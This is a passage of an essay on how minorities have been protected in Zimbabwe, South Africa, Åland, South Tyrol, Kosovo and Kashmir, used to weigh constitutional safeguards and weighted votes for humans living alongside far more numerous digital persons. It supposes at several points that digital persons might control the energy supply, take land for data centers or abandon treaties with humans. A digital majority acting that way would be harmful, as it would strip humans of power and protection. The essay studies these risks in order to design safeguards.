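Mugabe's party, ZANU, won 57 of the 80 other seats in 1980, so it had a majority without white support. Mugabe nevertheless gave important ministries to two whites, including Denis Norman, a farmers' leader who became minister of agriculture.

Ian Smith, the former Rhodesian prime minister, led the party that won all 20 white seats in 1980 and 15 of them in 1985. Mugabe took the 1985 result as proof that whites had rejected reconciliation and dropped Norman from the cabinet. The separate electorate let white voters choose members who answered to them, but the government needed nothing from those members.

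Parliament abolished the seats in 1987, a few months after the seven years ended. The remaining members then chose 20 replacements. Several were white, but they owed their places to the ruling party.

### The land clause and the farm seizures

At Zimbabwe's independence, about 6,000 white farmers held around 15.5 million hectares, roughly 40% of the country. In 1982 the government set a target of resettling 162,000 families, but by 1990 it had resettled only about 52,000. The compensation rules made land expensive, though drought, violence in the west of the country and other demands on the budget also slowed the program.

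Parliament weakened the property clause in December 1990, eight months after a 70% vote became enough to change it. The government could now take any rural land for resettlement and pay "fair" compensation within a reasonable time. Courts could no longer decide whether the amount was fair. About 4,500 large farmers, most of them white, still held some 11 million hectares in 1999.

The government attacked their property when it was in danger of losing power. Many white farmers supported the Movement for Democratic Change, a new opposition party, and helped it campaign against a draft constitution in February 2000. The draft would have kept a powerful presidency and let the state take farmland without paying for the soil unless Britain provided the money. About 55% of voters rejected it. Within weeks, veterans of the independence war began occupying white farms with the government's support.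 In April Parliament put the land provision into the existing constitution anyway.

Zimbabwe's Supreme Court ruled late in 2000 that the land program was unlawful. The government then forced out the chief justice, Anthony Gubbay, and a court with several new judges approved the program a year later. In 2005 Parliament barred owners from challenging seizures in court. By then most of the roughly 4,000 farmers who lost land had left.

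### What the farmers have received

In July 2020 Zimbabwe's government and farmers' organizations agreed on US$3.5 billion in compensation for buildings, irrigation and other improvements, but not for the land. The government pays 1% of an approved claim in cash and the rest in dollar bonds that mature in two to ten years and pay 2% interest, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe allocates further US$30 million as compensation programme for former commercial farmers*. If investors wanted a return of 10% a year, a ten-year bond on those terms would be worth about half its face value.

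Reports differ on how much the government has paid. ABC Color's *Zimbabue pagó cerca de 521 millones de dólares a granjeros blancos* (2026) quotes an official who gave a total of $508 million in bonds plus $12.6 million in cash, and it puts the number of farmers at 623. The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026) includes the cash in the $508 million. Either total is about 15% of what the government promised, and the cash alone is less than 0.4%.

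In August, The Zimbabwe Mail had put the bonds alone at $716.8 million. That figure may include bonds farmers had not yet accepted. The deputy finance minister, Kudakwashe Mnangagwa, said payments came through after farmers had "accepted and subscribed to the bonds" (*Zimbabwe’s payments to former white farmers reach $508million* (2026)).

Foreign owners whose governments had investment treaties with Zimbabwe get better terms, because they can claim for the land as well as the improvements. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026) reports that Zimbabwe has paid $40 million for 93 such farms, nearly a third of the $130.5 million in approved claims.

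The Zimbabwean cites an estimate that about 400 white farmers are farming again in joint ventures with black Zimbabweans who hold the land, and that another 400 never stopped but farm smaller areas.

### South Africa's argument over a veto

White South Africans had a stronger bargaining position. They made up about 11% of the population in the 1996 census, and their army was undefeated. In February 1990 the National Party, which had introduced apartheid in 1948, legalized the African National Congress (ANC) and released Nelson Mandela.

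The National Party wanted a constitution that would keep it in government after it lost its majority. In 1991 it proposed that the leaders of the largest parties share the presidency and decide by consensus. An upper house would give smaller parties far more weight than their share of the vote. The proposal would have given the National Party, which most whites supported, a lasting veto without mentioning race.

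Negotiations broke down in May 1992 over the majority an elected assembly would need to adopt a constitution. The government insisted on 75% for important subjects. The ANC offered 70%, and 75% for a bill of rights, as long as a referendum would settle the matter if the assembly was still deadlocked after six months. According to South African History Online, the ANC withdrew the offer later that month and turned to mass protests.

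A 75% threshold would not have given the National Party the veto it wanted. The negotiators eventually settled on two-thirds, and in 1994 the party won 99 of the 490 seats in the two houses that wrote the constitution. Blocking a text under the 75% rule would have taken 123 votes, so the party would still have needed allies. The ANC won 312 seats, 15 short of two-thirds, so it also needed allies to pass a text.

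### Slovo's sunset clause

Joe Slovo, a communist leader allied with the ANC, suggested a compromise in *Negotiations* (1992) under which the ANC would accept compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years and protect the jobs or pensions of existing civil servants. He told The Independent that neither side had won the struggle, so neither could expect the other to surrender in negotiations. He judged a concession by whether it would permanently block further progress.

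He also had a practical reason, which We the People South Africa's *The story of the Sunset Clause* explains. The ANC had no civil service of its own, and he thought it better to work with the old one than have it sabotage the new government. Others in the ANC were appalled. Pallo Jordan warned that by keeping the old police and army, the movement would be "building its own funeral pyre", according to Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa*.

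The ANC's leadership adopted the idea, and the interim constitution of 1993 included a version of it. Until 1999, any party with at least 20 of the National Assembly's 400 seats was entitled to a proportional share of cabinet posts. A party with 80 seats could name a deputy president. The National Party won 82, which gave it six ministers and made its leader, F. W. de Klerk, one of two deputy presidents.

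The National Party had no veto in the cabinet. The interim constitution asked ministers to work in a "consensus-seeking spirit", but the ANC could outvote the others. In May 1996 the National Party voted for the final constitution, and the next day de Klerk announced that it would leave the government. He objected to power-sharing ending in 1999 and argued that the country needed a strong opposition. The party won less than 7% of the vote in 1999 and disbanded in 2005.

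### Principles that a court could enforce

The National Party secured constitutional protections that were more durable than cabinet posts. Before the 1994 election, negotiators agreed on 34 principles that any final constitution had to respect, including fundamental rights, independent courts and special majorities for amendments. A new Constitutional Court had to certify that the elected assembly's constitution followed them.

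*The Constitutional Court's first ruling*, the court's own account, describes a hearing in July 1996 at which at least 47 advocates represented 29 parties, organizations and individuals. In September the judges unanimously refused to certify the constitutional text, partly because it did not protect the bill of rights well enough against amendment and gave the provinces too little power. The assembly revised the text, and the court approved the new version on 4 December in *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996).

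Some objectors wanted the property clause to guarantee compensation at market value, but the court rejected this. Under the clause, the state can't take property arbitrarily and must pay "just and equitable" compensation when it expropriates. The amount depends partly on market value, but also on how the owner acquired the property and how much the state invested in it. The clause also counts land reform as being in the public interest, and gives people who lost land under racial laws since 1913 a right to restitution or other redress.

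To change the clause, the government needs 267 of the 400 votes in the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. An attempt in 2021 to make expropriation without compensation easier won only 204 votes. The government then pursued an ordinary law. According to *High Court showdown* (Patel, 2026), President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Expropriation Act in January 2025, replacing a 1975 law. The new act lets the state pay "nil compensation" in some circumstances, such as when an owner has abandoned the land.

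Three judges in Cape Town heard five days of argument about the Expropriation Act in August 2026 (Hawker 2026, in *Unpacked*). The challengers are AfriForum, which campaigns mainly for Afrikaners, the Institute of Race Relations and the Democratic Alliance (DA), which is in the governing coalition. The DA defends property rights and also argues that fewer than the required five provinces lawfully voted for the bill (SABC News, *DA challenges legality of Expropriation Act in W. Cape High Court*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early October.

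Other rulings show that judges still enforce limits on the state. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal canceled the City of Tshwane's expropriation of private land because the city had no legal authority for it (Bizcommunity, *SCA denies Tshwane's land expropriation bid, enforces eviction order*, 2026). In September the Constitutional Court struck down a national law on public procurement because Parliament had not consulted the public properly (The Citizen, *ConCourt strikes down Public Procurement Act over flawed public participation process*, 2026). A city, a province, a trade union and a group of investigative journalists brought that case.

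### What white South Africans kept

Whites have no reserved seats or veto in South Africa, but on average they are still much richer than other South Africans. Statistics South Africa's censuses and its latest survey of household income give these averages, in rand and without adjusting for inflation:

| Year | Black households | White households | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 22,522 | 193,820 | 8.6 |
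| 2011 | 60,613 | 365,134 | 6.0 |
| 2022–23 | 143,632 | 676,375 | 4.7 |

The gap has narrowed because black incomes grew faster, though the surveys use different methods. Black households are larger, so the gap per person is wider than the gap in the table.

Wealth has changed less. Chatterjee, Czajka and Gethin estimated that the richest tenth of South Africans owned about 86% of all wealth, and found no sign that this share had fallen between 1993 and 2017. They measured inequality among all adults rather than between races. A 2017 government audit, which did compare races, found that whites owned 72% of individually owned farmland and black Africans 4%.

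### Why did the two settlements turn out differently?

General rights were not always enough to protect the white minority. Zimbabwe's farmers had a general right to property, and judges upheld it until the government replaced them. South Africa's bill of rights is still in force, however, while group privileges such as the white seats and the National Party's cabinet posts disappeared quickly.

A general right is stronger when many people use it. Trade unions, journalists and opposition parties rely on South Africa's constitution, so they have a reason to defend the court that enforces it. By contrast, Zimbabwe's rule about compensation for landowners did little for most rural black Zimbabweans, because they lived on communal land they did not own.

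Economic dependence is a less convincing explanation. Zimbabwe relied heavily on white farms for its exports, but that did not stop a government that feared losing an election from seizing them. The economy shrank by roughly 40% in the eight years after the seizures began. South Africa may have been more careful because whites had money and skills throughout the economy, not just in farming. The ANC could have rewritten the property clause between 2004 and 2009, when it had 279 seats in the Assembly and led all nine provincial governments, but it didn't. Humans could not count on similar restraint if digital persons could do all the work humans do.

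Party competition hurt the white minority in Zimbabwe but helped it in South Africa. When Mugabe's party faced a serious challenger, white farmers became targets because they supported the challenger, and the party used violence to stay in office. When the ANC lost its majority in 2024, it accepted the result and, needing partners, formed a coalition that included the DA, the party most white voters support. Competition could still turn against white South Africans, because parties that want faster land seizures also compete for the ANC's voters.

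In both countries, the settlement left whites with most of the best farmland. Zimbabwe's ten-year clause protected white owners but did not satisfy the demand for land, which the government could revive when it needed support. South Africa put restitution and land reform into the property clause, so people with claims could go to court. The government had planned to transfer 30% of white-owned farmland by 1999, but nearly two decades after that date it had transferred about a tenth, by official counts. South Africa's settlement has lasted longer than Zimbabwe's, but it may not have resolved the land question either.

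Humans should therefore deal with digital persons' strongest claims while human protections are still secure. Those claims might include back pay for forced work, or ownership of the computers that digital persons run on. If humans used a ten-year guarantee only to postpone the claims, they would face them later with fewer votes and less to offer.

They should also look for rights that digital persons want for themselves. A rule against taking property without compensation would protect a human's house and a digital person's computer, so both would have a reason to keep it. But the majority could make an exception for a kind of property that mostly humans owned, as Zimbabwe did with farmland. For example, a law that let the state take any building with bedrooms would mostly affect humans without mentioning them, so courts would need the power to judge it by its effects.

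## Can self-government protect a tiny minority better than a share in central power?

White politicians in Zimbabwe and South Africa bargained mainly over seats, cabinet posts and rights that national courts would enforce. A minority can instead ask the central government to give up control of some decisions. The Åland Islands, between Finland and Sweden, have about 30,000 people, roughly half a percent of Finland's population. Their one member of the 200-seat Finnish parliament can't block anything alone, but the islanders run their own schools, hospitals and police, and Finland can't change this arrangement without their consent.

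### How Åland got its autonomy

Sweden lost Åland to Russia in 1809, along with the rest of Finland. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders, nearly all of whom spoke Swedish, wanted to rejoin Sweden. Finland's parliament offered them autonomy in 1920, but they refused. According to Aarhus University, Britain feared that they would declare union with Sweden on their own and took the dispute to the new League of Nations.

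In a resolution of 24 June, the Council of the League of Nations (1921) gave Finland sovereignty over the Åland Islands but required guarantees for the islanders. Schools would teach in Swedish, islanders would keep ownership of the land, newcomers would face limits on voting, and the governor would need the population's confidence. Sweden protested that the Council had ignored the islanders' wishes, but accepted the decision. In the *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (FCDO, 1922), ten heads of state agreed in October 1921 to keep the islands unfortified and neutral.

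According to Finlex's *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (2021), an English translation of the current law, Åland's parliament legislates on education, health care, planning, the environment, farming, local taxes and most policing. Finland keeps foreign policy, defense, the courts and most criminal law. It collects the main taxes and pays Åland a fixed share of state revenue, a little under half a percent. Finland's president can annul an Åland law only if it exceeds the islands' powers or affects state security, and must first ask the Supreme Court for an opinion.

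Only people with a "right of domicile" can vote for Åland's parliament or buy land there without restriction. Children who live on the islands inherit this right from a parent. Other Finnish citizens can normally get it after five years there if they speak adequate Swedish. The rule protects the islanders' control of Åland without requiring any particular ancestry.

Finland's parliament can change Åland's Autonomy Act only by the procedure for amending the constitution, and only if Åland's parliament approves the change by two-thirds of the votes cast. Åland's parliament has 30 members, so 11 of them, representing about 0.2% of Finland's population, can block a change that everyone else in the country supports.

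The same rule makes it hard for Åland to gain anything new. According to a Finnish justice ministry report, a working group finished a draft of a modernized act in June 2026 (Oikeusministeriö, *Ahvenanmaan itsehallintolain uudistaminen*, 2026). Four months later the government announced that it would not complete the reform before the next election. In a Swedish People's Party press release, Mats Löfström, Åland's member of the Finnish parliament, called this a failure after more than 15 years of work (Suomen ruotsalainen kansanpuolue, *Löfström itsehallintolain kokonaisuudistuksen keskeytymisestä*, 2026).

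Åland's international protection is also weaker than it looks. Under the 1921 agreement, its parliament could complain through the Finnish government to the Council of the League of Nations, which could consult the international court. Spiliopoulou Åkermark (2025) shows in *International guarantees for territorial autonomies* that the islanders never used this right before the Second World War. The League ended in 1946, and the United Nations did not take over the procedure. She argues that the obligations still bind Finland under international law, but calls the complaint route "frozen".

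### South Tyrol and its protecting state

South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province in northern Italy, has had a more active protector in Austria. Italy took the province from Austria after the First World War, and Mussolini's government suppressed German in schools and public offices. In a 1946 treaty with Austria, Italy promised German speakers self-government. But Italy then joined the province to Trentino in a region where Italian speakers were the majority, and gave the region most of the powers.

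As a party to the treaty, Austria could object, and it took the dispute to the UN in 1960. South Tyrolean militants were bombing electricity pylons at the time. After long negotiations, a new statute in 1972 moved most of the powers to the province. Public jobs there now depend partly on which language group residents declare. Austria declared the dispute settled in 1992.

South Tyrol later lost some of its powers, although nobody repealed the statute. Südtirol News' *Autonomiereform endgültig genehmigt* (2026) traces the losses to a 2001 constitutional reform, which was supposed to leave regions every power not expressly reserved for the state. But Italy's Constitutional Court interpreted these reserved powers so broadly that they extended into subjects the province had governed.

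A reform that took effect on 23 June 2026 restores the province's powers over planning, roads, public services and the use of water to generate electricity. It also gives it exclusive powers over trade and the environment. Future changes to the statute will need the consent of the regional council and both provincial parliaments, and can't reduce autonomy below its present level. The Senate gave final approval by 129 votes to none, with 48 abstentions.

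Secolo Trentino's *Riforma Statuto Trentino-Alto Adige, sì del Senato* (2026) reports that the Südtiroler Heimatbund, a South Tyrolean group that campaigns against Italian rule, thinks the reform weakens some guarantees. It particularly objects to a shorter residence requirement for voting in provincial elections. Italians who move to the province will now wait two years instead of four, according to Head Topics' *South Tyrol Autonomy Reform Approved*.

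South Tyrol also still needs votes in Rome. Meinhard Durnwalder, a senator from the SVP, the province's main party, says in stol.it's *Autonomiereform endgültig beschlossen* that narrow margins make every vote that needs an absolute majority precarious. UnserTirol24's *Wahlreform* (2026) reports that the SVP backed a new national electoral law in the lower house in October 2026 after negotiating safeguards for the province's seats. A few members of parliament can help defend an autonomous territory when the larger parties need their support, so humans with self-rule should still want seats in the central legislature.

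### How Serbia and India got around the need for consent

Kosovo, a province of Serbia within Yugoslavia, once had more power than Åland has today. More than three-quarters of its people were Albanian. Under the 1974 constitution it had its own assembly, courts and police, and one of eight votes in Yugoslavia's collective presidency. Serbia needed the assembly's consent to change the province's status.

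Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's leader, rose to power partly by championing Kosovo's Serb minority. His government pressured the province's Albanian leaders and proposed amendments that would give Serbia control of Kosovo's police and courts. On 23 March 1989 Kosovo's assembly approved them, with armored vehicles outside the building. Witnesses reported that officials who were not members also voted. The amendments also removed the assembly's right to refuse later changes. More than 20 people died in protests, and Serbia dissolved the assembly in 1990. It kept Kosovo's seat in the Yugoslav presidency and gave it to an ally.

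India obtained consent to change Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy without putting soldiers in the legislature. The mostly Muslim state had joined India in 1947 on condition that the central government would control only defense, foreign affairs and communications. Article 370 of India's constitution let the president extend other central powers to the state, but for most subjects the state government had to agree. The president could end the special status only if the state's constituent assembly, which wrote its constitution, recommended it.

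That assembly dissolved in 1957 without recommending an end to Article 370, and many people concluded that the article had become permanent. But over the following decades, presidents used their other power to extend most of India's constitution to the state, usually with the agreement of state governments friendly to the central government.

By August 2019 the state had no elected government or legislature, and the central government was ruling it directly. The president then ended its special status in three steps:

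1. On 5 August he issued an order with the agreement of the "state government", which at that point meant a governor appointed by Delhi. The order changed a different article, on how to interpret the constitution, so that "constituent assembly" in Article 370 would mean the state's legislative assembly.
2. Because the legislative assembly no longer existed, India's Parliament exercised its powers and recommended that Article 370 cease to operate.
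3. On 6 August the president acted on that recommendation.

Parliament also divided the state into two territories under closer central control. The government detained thousands of people and cut off telephone and internet services.

In December 2023 all five Supreme Court judges who heard the case upheld the end of the special status. They held that changing the meaning of "constituent assembly" was an unlawful way to amend Article 370. This did not change the result, because they also held that the article was temporary and that the president could end it without a recommendation once the constituent assembly no longer existed. The court accepted the separation of Ladakh, one of the two new territories. It did not decide whether the rest could lawfully lose its statehood, because the government had promised to restore statehood.

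Serbia pressed Kosovo's assembly to accept less autonomy, while India's central government consented to the end of Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy on the state's behalf. Finland's president can dissolve Åland's parliament but must then call an election there, and nobody in Helsinki can consent in the parliament's place. Reducing a human territory's autonomy should likewise require the consent of human voters or a body they elect. If that body ceased to exist, consent should be treated as refused.

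### Why have Åland and South Tyrol lasted?

The difference probably depended more on whether people accepted the territory's boundary and who lived inside it than on having a boundary, since all four territories had one. Åland is a group of islands where almost everyone spoke Swedish. Kashmir's borders were in dispute, and many people in mostly Hindu Jammu wanted closer ties with the rest of India. Size does not explain the difference. Jammu and Kashmir had about 1% of India's population, close to South Tyrol's share of Italy's, and Kosovo had about 17% of Serbia's.

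Austria helped South Tyrol as an outside guarantor because it had a treaty to invoke and was not trying to take the province by force. Pakistan claimed Kashmir and fought wars over it, which made many Indians see the state's autonomy as a security risk. The guarantors of Cyprus had troops and aims of their own. But a guarantor can't fully explain Åland's success, because the complaint procedure there was never used and ended eighty years ago.

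Low stakes better explain the case of Åland. Finland gives up little revenue and has no reason to fear an attack from the islands, and Åland's one seat rarely affects who governs the country. Kosovo had a central place in Serbian nationalism and a vote in the Yugoslav presidency that Milošević wanted. South Tyrol fits this explanation less well, since its rivers produce valuable electricity and the dispute was once violent. Four cases can't show which condition mattered most.

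Humans might have trouble meeting any of these conditions. A state with a human majority could act as guarantor, but only as long as one existed. Letting humans govern a cool, thinly populated valley with a large river might seem harmless at first, but the stakes could rise quickly if digital persons needed land for new data centers.

### What could humans decide for themselves?

Åland's division of powers gives a rough idea of what a human territory could run alone:

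| Subject | Who decides for Åland | Could humans decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Schools and health care | Mostly Åland | Yes, if they could pay for them |
| Planning and the local environment | Åland | Mostly, but not pollution from outside |
| Nuclear power plants on the islands | Finland, with Åland's consent | Yes, within the territory |
| The main taxes | Finland | Not if most income came from outside |
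| Courts and most criminal law | Finland | Only in disputes between humans |
| Defense | Finland | Probably not |

Energy would be the hardest subject to separate. Suppose a human territory generated a fifth of its electricity and bought the rest from a grid that digital persons controlled. If the price tripled, the territory's hospitals might have to close, even though it had full control of health care. Humans could reduce this risk by choosing land with plenty of energy, but that would also make the land more tempting to take.

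Security would be nearly as difficult. Human police could patrol the streets, but an attack on the territory's computers could come from anywhere, and digital persons might be the only ones fast enough to stop it. The territory would then depend for its defense on the majority it was meant to protect humans from.

A self-governing territory would also leave out most humans unless they moved there. Fewer than a tenth of Finland's Swedish speakers live on Åland, and the rest rely on national language laws. Humans outside it could still have their own schools or family law, but they would share land, energy and most courts with their digital neighbors.

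### One constitution or two peoples?

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI could be a person without being able to feel anything. They ask whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitutional order, or might instead relate as distinct groups under something like the law of peoples. This is the philosopher John Rawls's term for the principles that should govern relations between self-governing peoples, such as keeping treaties and not interfering in one another's affairs. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave the question open.

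Two constitutions would solve the problem of copied voters in human elections, because digital persons would vote in their own. But humans would lose their vote in the legislature that controlled most of the energy, and would have to rely on a treaty. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that cooperation between humans rests partly on roughly equal power and a shared vulnerability to attack. Both conditions might be missing between humans and digital persons, so digital persons might have little reason to keep a treaty that became burdensome. Under a shared constitution, humans could at least use courts that digital persons also needed, though this would not remove the danger.

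Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether a human could opt in to the constitution for artificial persons, and vice versa. If any digital person could join the human side, a company could fill the human territory's electorate with copies. Åland's five-year residence requirement would only delay this, and a language test would exclude almost no digital minds. The territory could cap the number of digital voters it admits each year, such as one for every thousand humans, but it would then be selecting voters by their kind of mind, which Åland does not do.

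Åland's arrangement falls between the two models. The islanders are Finnish citizens under Finland's constitution, but neither Finland nor Åland can change the Autonomy Act alone. Each also appoints two members to a joint delegation, which gives opinions on Åland's laws and settles some disputes over land and money. Humans and digital persons could use a similar board to divide electricity. With equal numbers on each side, the board could easily deadlock, so the law would have to guarantee humans enough electricity to live on until it agreed.

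## Is it fair to give a human's vote more weight than a digital person's?

Self-government would leave humans and digital persons with fewer decisions to make together, but these would probably still include decisions about energy, defense and the main taxes. A tiny human minority could have much influence over those decisions only if each human counted for more than each digital person.

Suppose 8 billion humans live beside 8 trillion digital persons and hold 30% of the votes. Digital persons would outnumber humans 1,000 to one but hold only 70% of the votes, so a human's vote would weigh about 430 times as much as a digital person's. The widest gap in the US Senate, between Wyoming and California, is 67 to one.

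The ratio makes the digital persons' loss look larger than it is. With equal votes they would hold 99.9% of the total, so a 70% share reduces the weight of each digital vote by about 30%. Most of the gap comes from multiplying each human's weight by 300. That reduction could still change who governs. If every human sided with 29% of the digital persons, they would win with just over half the votes, against the wishes of 71% of the population.

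### Do digital persons have a claim to an equal vote?

Giving human votes more weight would wrong nobody if digital minds could not be persons. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so giving any artefact legal personhood would damage justice and democracy. She adds that anything a manufacturer can replicate quickly would become "just a vector of power for capital" if it had legal responsibility.

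Her point about replication is a strong argument against giving every mass-produced mind a vote, but it does not show that an emulation nobody has copied has no claim to one. That conclusion depends on her view that no artefact could be a human's peer, which she asserts in this short letter and leaves for her longer papers.

Several US states have written a similar position into law. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or include related provisions. The main motives are religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable for harm. Missouri's *HB 1746*, for example, excludes all AI systems from the legal definition of a person and declares them non-sentient. According to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026),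 a Wisconsin bill would also have barred AI systems from marrying.

Sources disagree about how many of these bills have passed. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts four, including one in Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah but describes Tennessee's bill as pending. It also reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and objects that such laws close the question of AI personhood permanently. That objection seems too strong, since a later legislature can repeal an ordinary law. A legislature also can't make a system unable to feel by declaring it so.

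Political theorists approach this question by asking who belongs to the "demos", the group that should govern itself. *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman 2022) collects eleven papers on this. In one, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg apply the two leading answers to AI. One answer includes everyone a decision affects, and the other everyone subject to the law.

Neither answer excludes machines as such. But decisions also affect rivers and viruses, so Beckman and Rosenberg add conditions. A voter must have interests that matter politically, which may require consciousness, and must be capable of political action. On the most demanding view, this includes judging whether the law's authority is legitimate. They are unsure whether any AI will ever meet these conditions.

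The simplest version of the second answer treats only legal persons as subject to the law. A state could then remove digital minds' claim to a vote by declaring that they are not legal persons, as the US bills do. That version is a poor test of fairness, because a legislature could exclude any group in the same way.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that denying a digital mind any political say could wrong it. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and trains until her goals suit its purposes. Disenfranchisement is one of ten ways they think the company wrongs her. Emma lives under laws she cannot influence, and the company stops her from developing political views in case those views annoy its customers. Because her mind works much like an adult human's, Bradley and Saad infer that she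 has a similar interest in political participation.

This argument is persuasive for emulations, but less so for AI systems that work very differently from human brains. It also concerns a mind with no vote at all, whereas a digital person with 1/430 of a human's vote would have some say. The case for an equal vote therefore needs a further argument.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw on John Rawls's idea that anyone with two abilities is a full and equal member of society. The first is a sense of justice, which means being able to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. People have these abilities to different degrees, but everyone above a minimum counts equally. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that current AI systems reach that minimum, but see no reason why a machine would need feelings to do so.

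Their argument also rules out weighting votes by how much a mind can feel. They imagine a machine that has both abilities but no feelings, and then gets an upgrade that makes it as sentient as a shrimp. It would be strange if that upgrade raised its standing from a chair's to a citizen's. Ranking citizens by how much they feel would also create a caste system, in which a human with a reduced capacity for pleasure would rank below other humans. If somebody built a machine that felt more than humans do, it would rank above them.

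Howells-Whitaker and Lazar nevertheless reject simply giving artificial persons the same rights as humans. If a system can copy itself and merge with its copies, there may be no clear answer to how many persons it contains, and so how many votes it should have. They think political philosophy will have to rethink one person, one vote for this reason. But uncertainty about how many persons there are doesn't justify giving one undoubted person's vote less weight than another's.

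### The case for equal votes

Charles Beitz argues in *Political Equality* (1989) that political rules should be ones every citizen could reasonably accept, and that citizens have good reason to reject rules that mark them as inferior. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that because people disagree about justice and tend to be biased toward their own interests, a society that gives some people's judgment more weight can't publicly treat everyone as an equal. Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None II* (2014), sees equal opportunity to influence decisions as a safeguard against social hierarchy.

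If an emulation and a human shared an office, paid the same taxes and disagreed about a pension law, it would take about 430 emulations to cancel the human's one vote. Even if the emulation knew that digital persons together held 70% of the votes, it would still rank far below its colleague. Beitz's view leaves the most room for unequal votes, because he does not require equal power in every case. Humans would need to give a reason for the difference that the emulation could accept without accepting that it was inferior.

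In *Reynolds v. Sims*, decided in June 1964, the US Supreme Court considered much smaller inequalities in the legislature of Alabama, which had not redrawn its districts to match population since 1901. Lowndes County had one state senator for 15,417 people, and Jefferson County had one for more than 600,000, a ratio of about 41 to one. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres," and the court required both houses of a state legislature to have districts of roughly equal population.

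On the same day, the court decided *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly of Colorado*. In 1962 about 64% of Colorado's voters had approved a plan that let districts with a third of the population elect most of the state senate. The plan won a majority in every county, and voters rejected an alternative based on population. The court struck the plan down by six votes to three, holding that a majority cannot vote away an individual's constitutional rights. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented, thought the people of Colorado could reasonably choose to give thinly populated regions more influence.

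The largest gap between Colorado's senate districts was under four to one. If digital voters approved a ratio of 430 to one in a referendum, then by the reasoning in *Lucas*, their approval would not settle whether the rule was fair to the digital persons who voted against it, let alone to those created afterwards.

Humans might reply that the same court accepts the US Senate. Warren distinguished the Senate from state legislatures because it came from a bargain among states forming a union. Humans and digital persons could strike a founding bargain too. But such a bargain better explains why unequal votes are lawful than why they are fair, especially to people who had no part in it.

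### Is favoring humans like favoring a race?

Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles for judging how humans treat digital minds. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on a brain and the other on a computer chip. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, this holds even if they came into existence differently, for instance if one was born and the other was made in a factory. An exact emulation of a human voter would therefore have the same moral status as the voter.

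Equal status does not always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman note that a life-saving treatment might go to a younger patient, who would benefit more from it, and that parents may favor their own children. These examples don't help much with votes, because a state has a duty to be impartial among its citizens, and parents have no such duty toward children in general.

Shulman and Bostrom offer one reason why favoring humans might differ from racial supremacy. Some digital minds might differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so it would not be surprising if humans owed them different things. This reason does not apply to emulations, or to minds whose needs or moral status are greater than a human's.

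Another possible defense is that people can legitimately favor members of their own community, as states do when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. But digital persons might work as advisers, administrators or personal assistants, and Shulman and Bostrom observe that humans could have closer ties to them than to distant human strangers. Social ties could not justify a rule that gave a newly arrived human 430 times the vote of a digital colleague.

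Humans would also be judging their own case. In Bowman's collection, the political theorist Robert Goodin recalls that middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 were reluctant to extend it to others, because new voters would dilute their power. Humans outnumbered a thousand to one by digital people would have more to fear than dilution, but that fear would also make it harder for them to judge impartially whether their votes should count for more.

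### Should people with more at stake have more votes?

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that the basic democratic ideal is power in proportion to people's stakes in a decision, rather than equal power. A 30% human share would fit this principle only if each human had about 430 times as much at stake as each digital person. That could be true of a decision to close every human hospital, but it is less likely for a decision about electricity, which might leave humans without heating but switch some digital persons off altogether.

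On many subjects, the principle would favor digital persons. Those that ran faster than human brains would experience each law as lasting longer. Shulman and Bostrom expect that there would be economic pressure to delete digital minds as soon as newer versions could earn more on the same computers. Many digital persons might therefore be psychologically mature, very recently created and close to death. Others might be "super-beneficiaries", which could gain far more well-being than a human from the same resources.

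There is a similar debate about age. One argument for giving older voters less weight is that they have fewer years left to live with the results. Axel Gosseries, in another paper in Bowman's collection, finds the main arguments for age-weighted votes initially plausible but open to serious and perhaps insurmountable objections. If votes were weighted by the years a voter had left, the vote of any digital person who could live indefinitely would count for more than any human's.

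Someone would also have to measure the stakes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, following Rawls, think a liberal state should not inspect how strongly its citizens feel or want things. A constitution could avoid most of that inspection by assigning extra weight only on broad subjects, for example by giving humans more say over human schools and digital persons more say over the rules for deletion and backups. But that would be closer to a veto on a few subjects than to 30% of the votes on everything.

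### Permanent minorities and disadvantaged groups

Christiano recognizes a problem with equal votes when the same minority loses on almost every issue. Its members live in a society that others have arranged almost entirely to suit themselves. He thinks this treats them as less than equals and weakens the authority of the majority's decisions.

In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), law professor Lani Guinier argued that majority rule is fair only if the winners change from time to time, so that everyone gets a turn. She gave the example of Brother Rice High School in Chicago, where the senior class chose the music for its 1991 prom by majority preference. Most students were white, and Black students whose choices kept losing organized their own prom.

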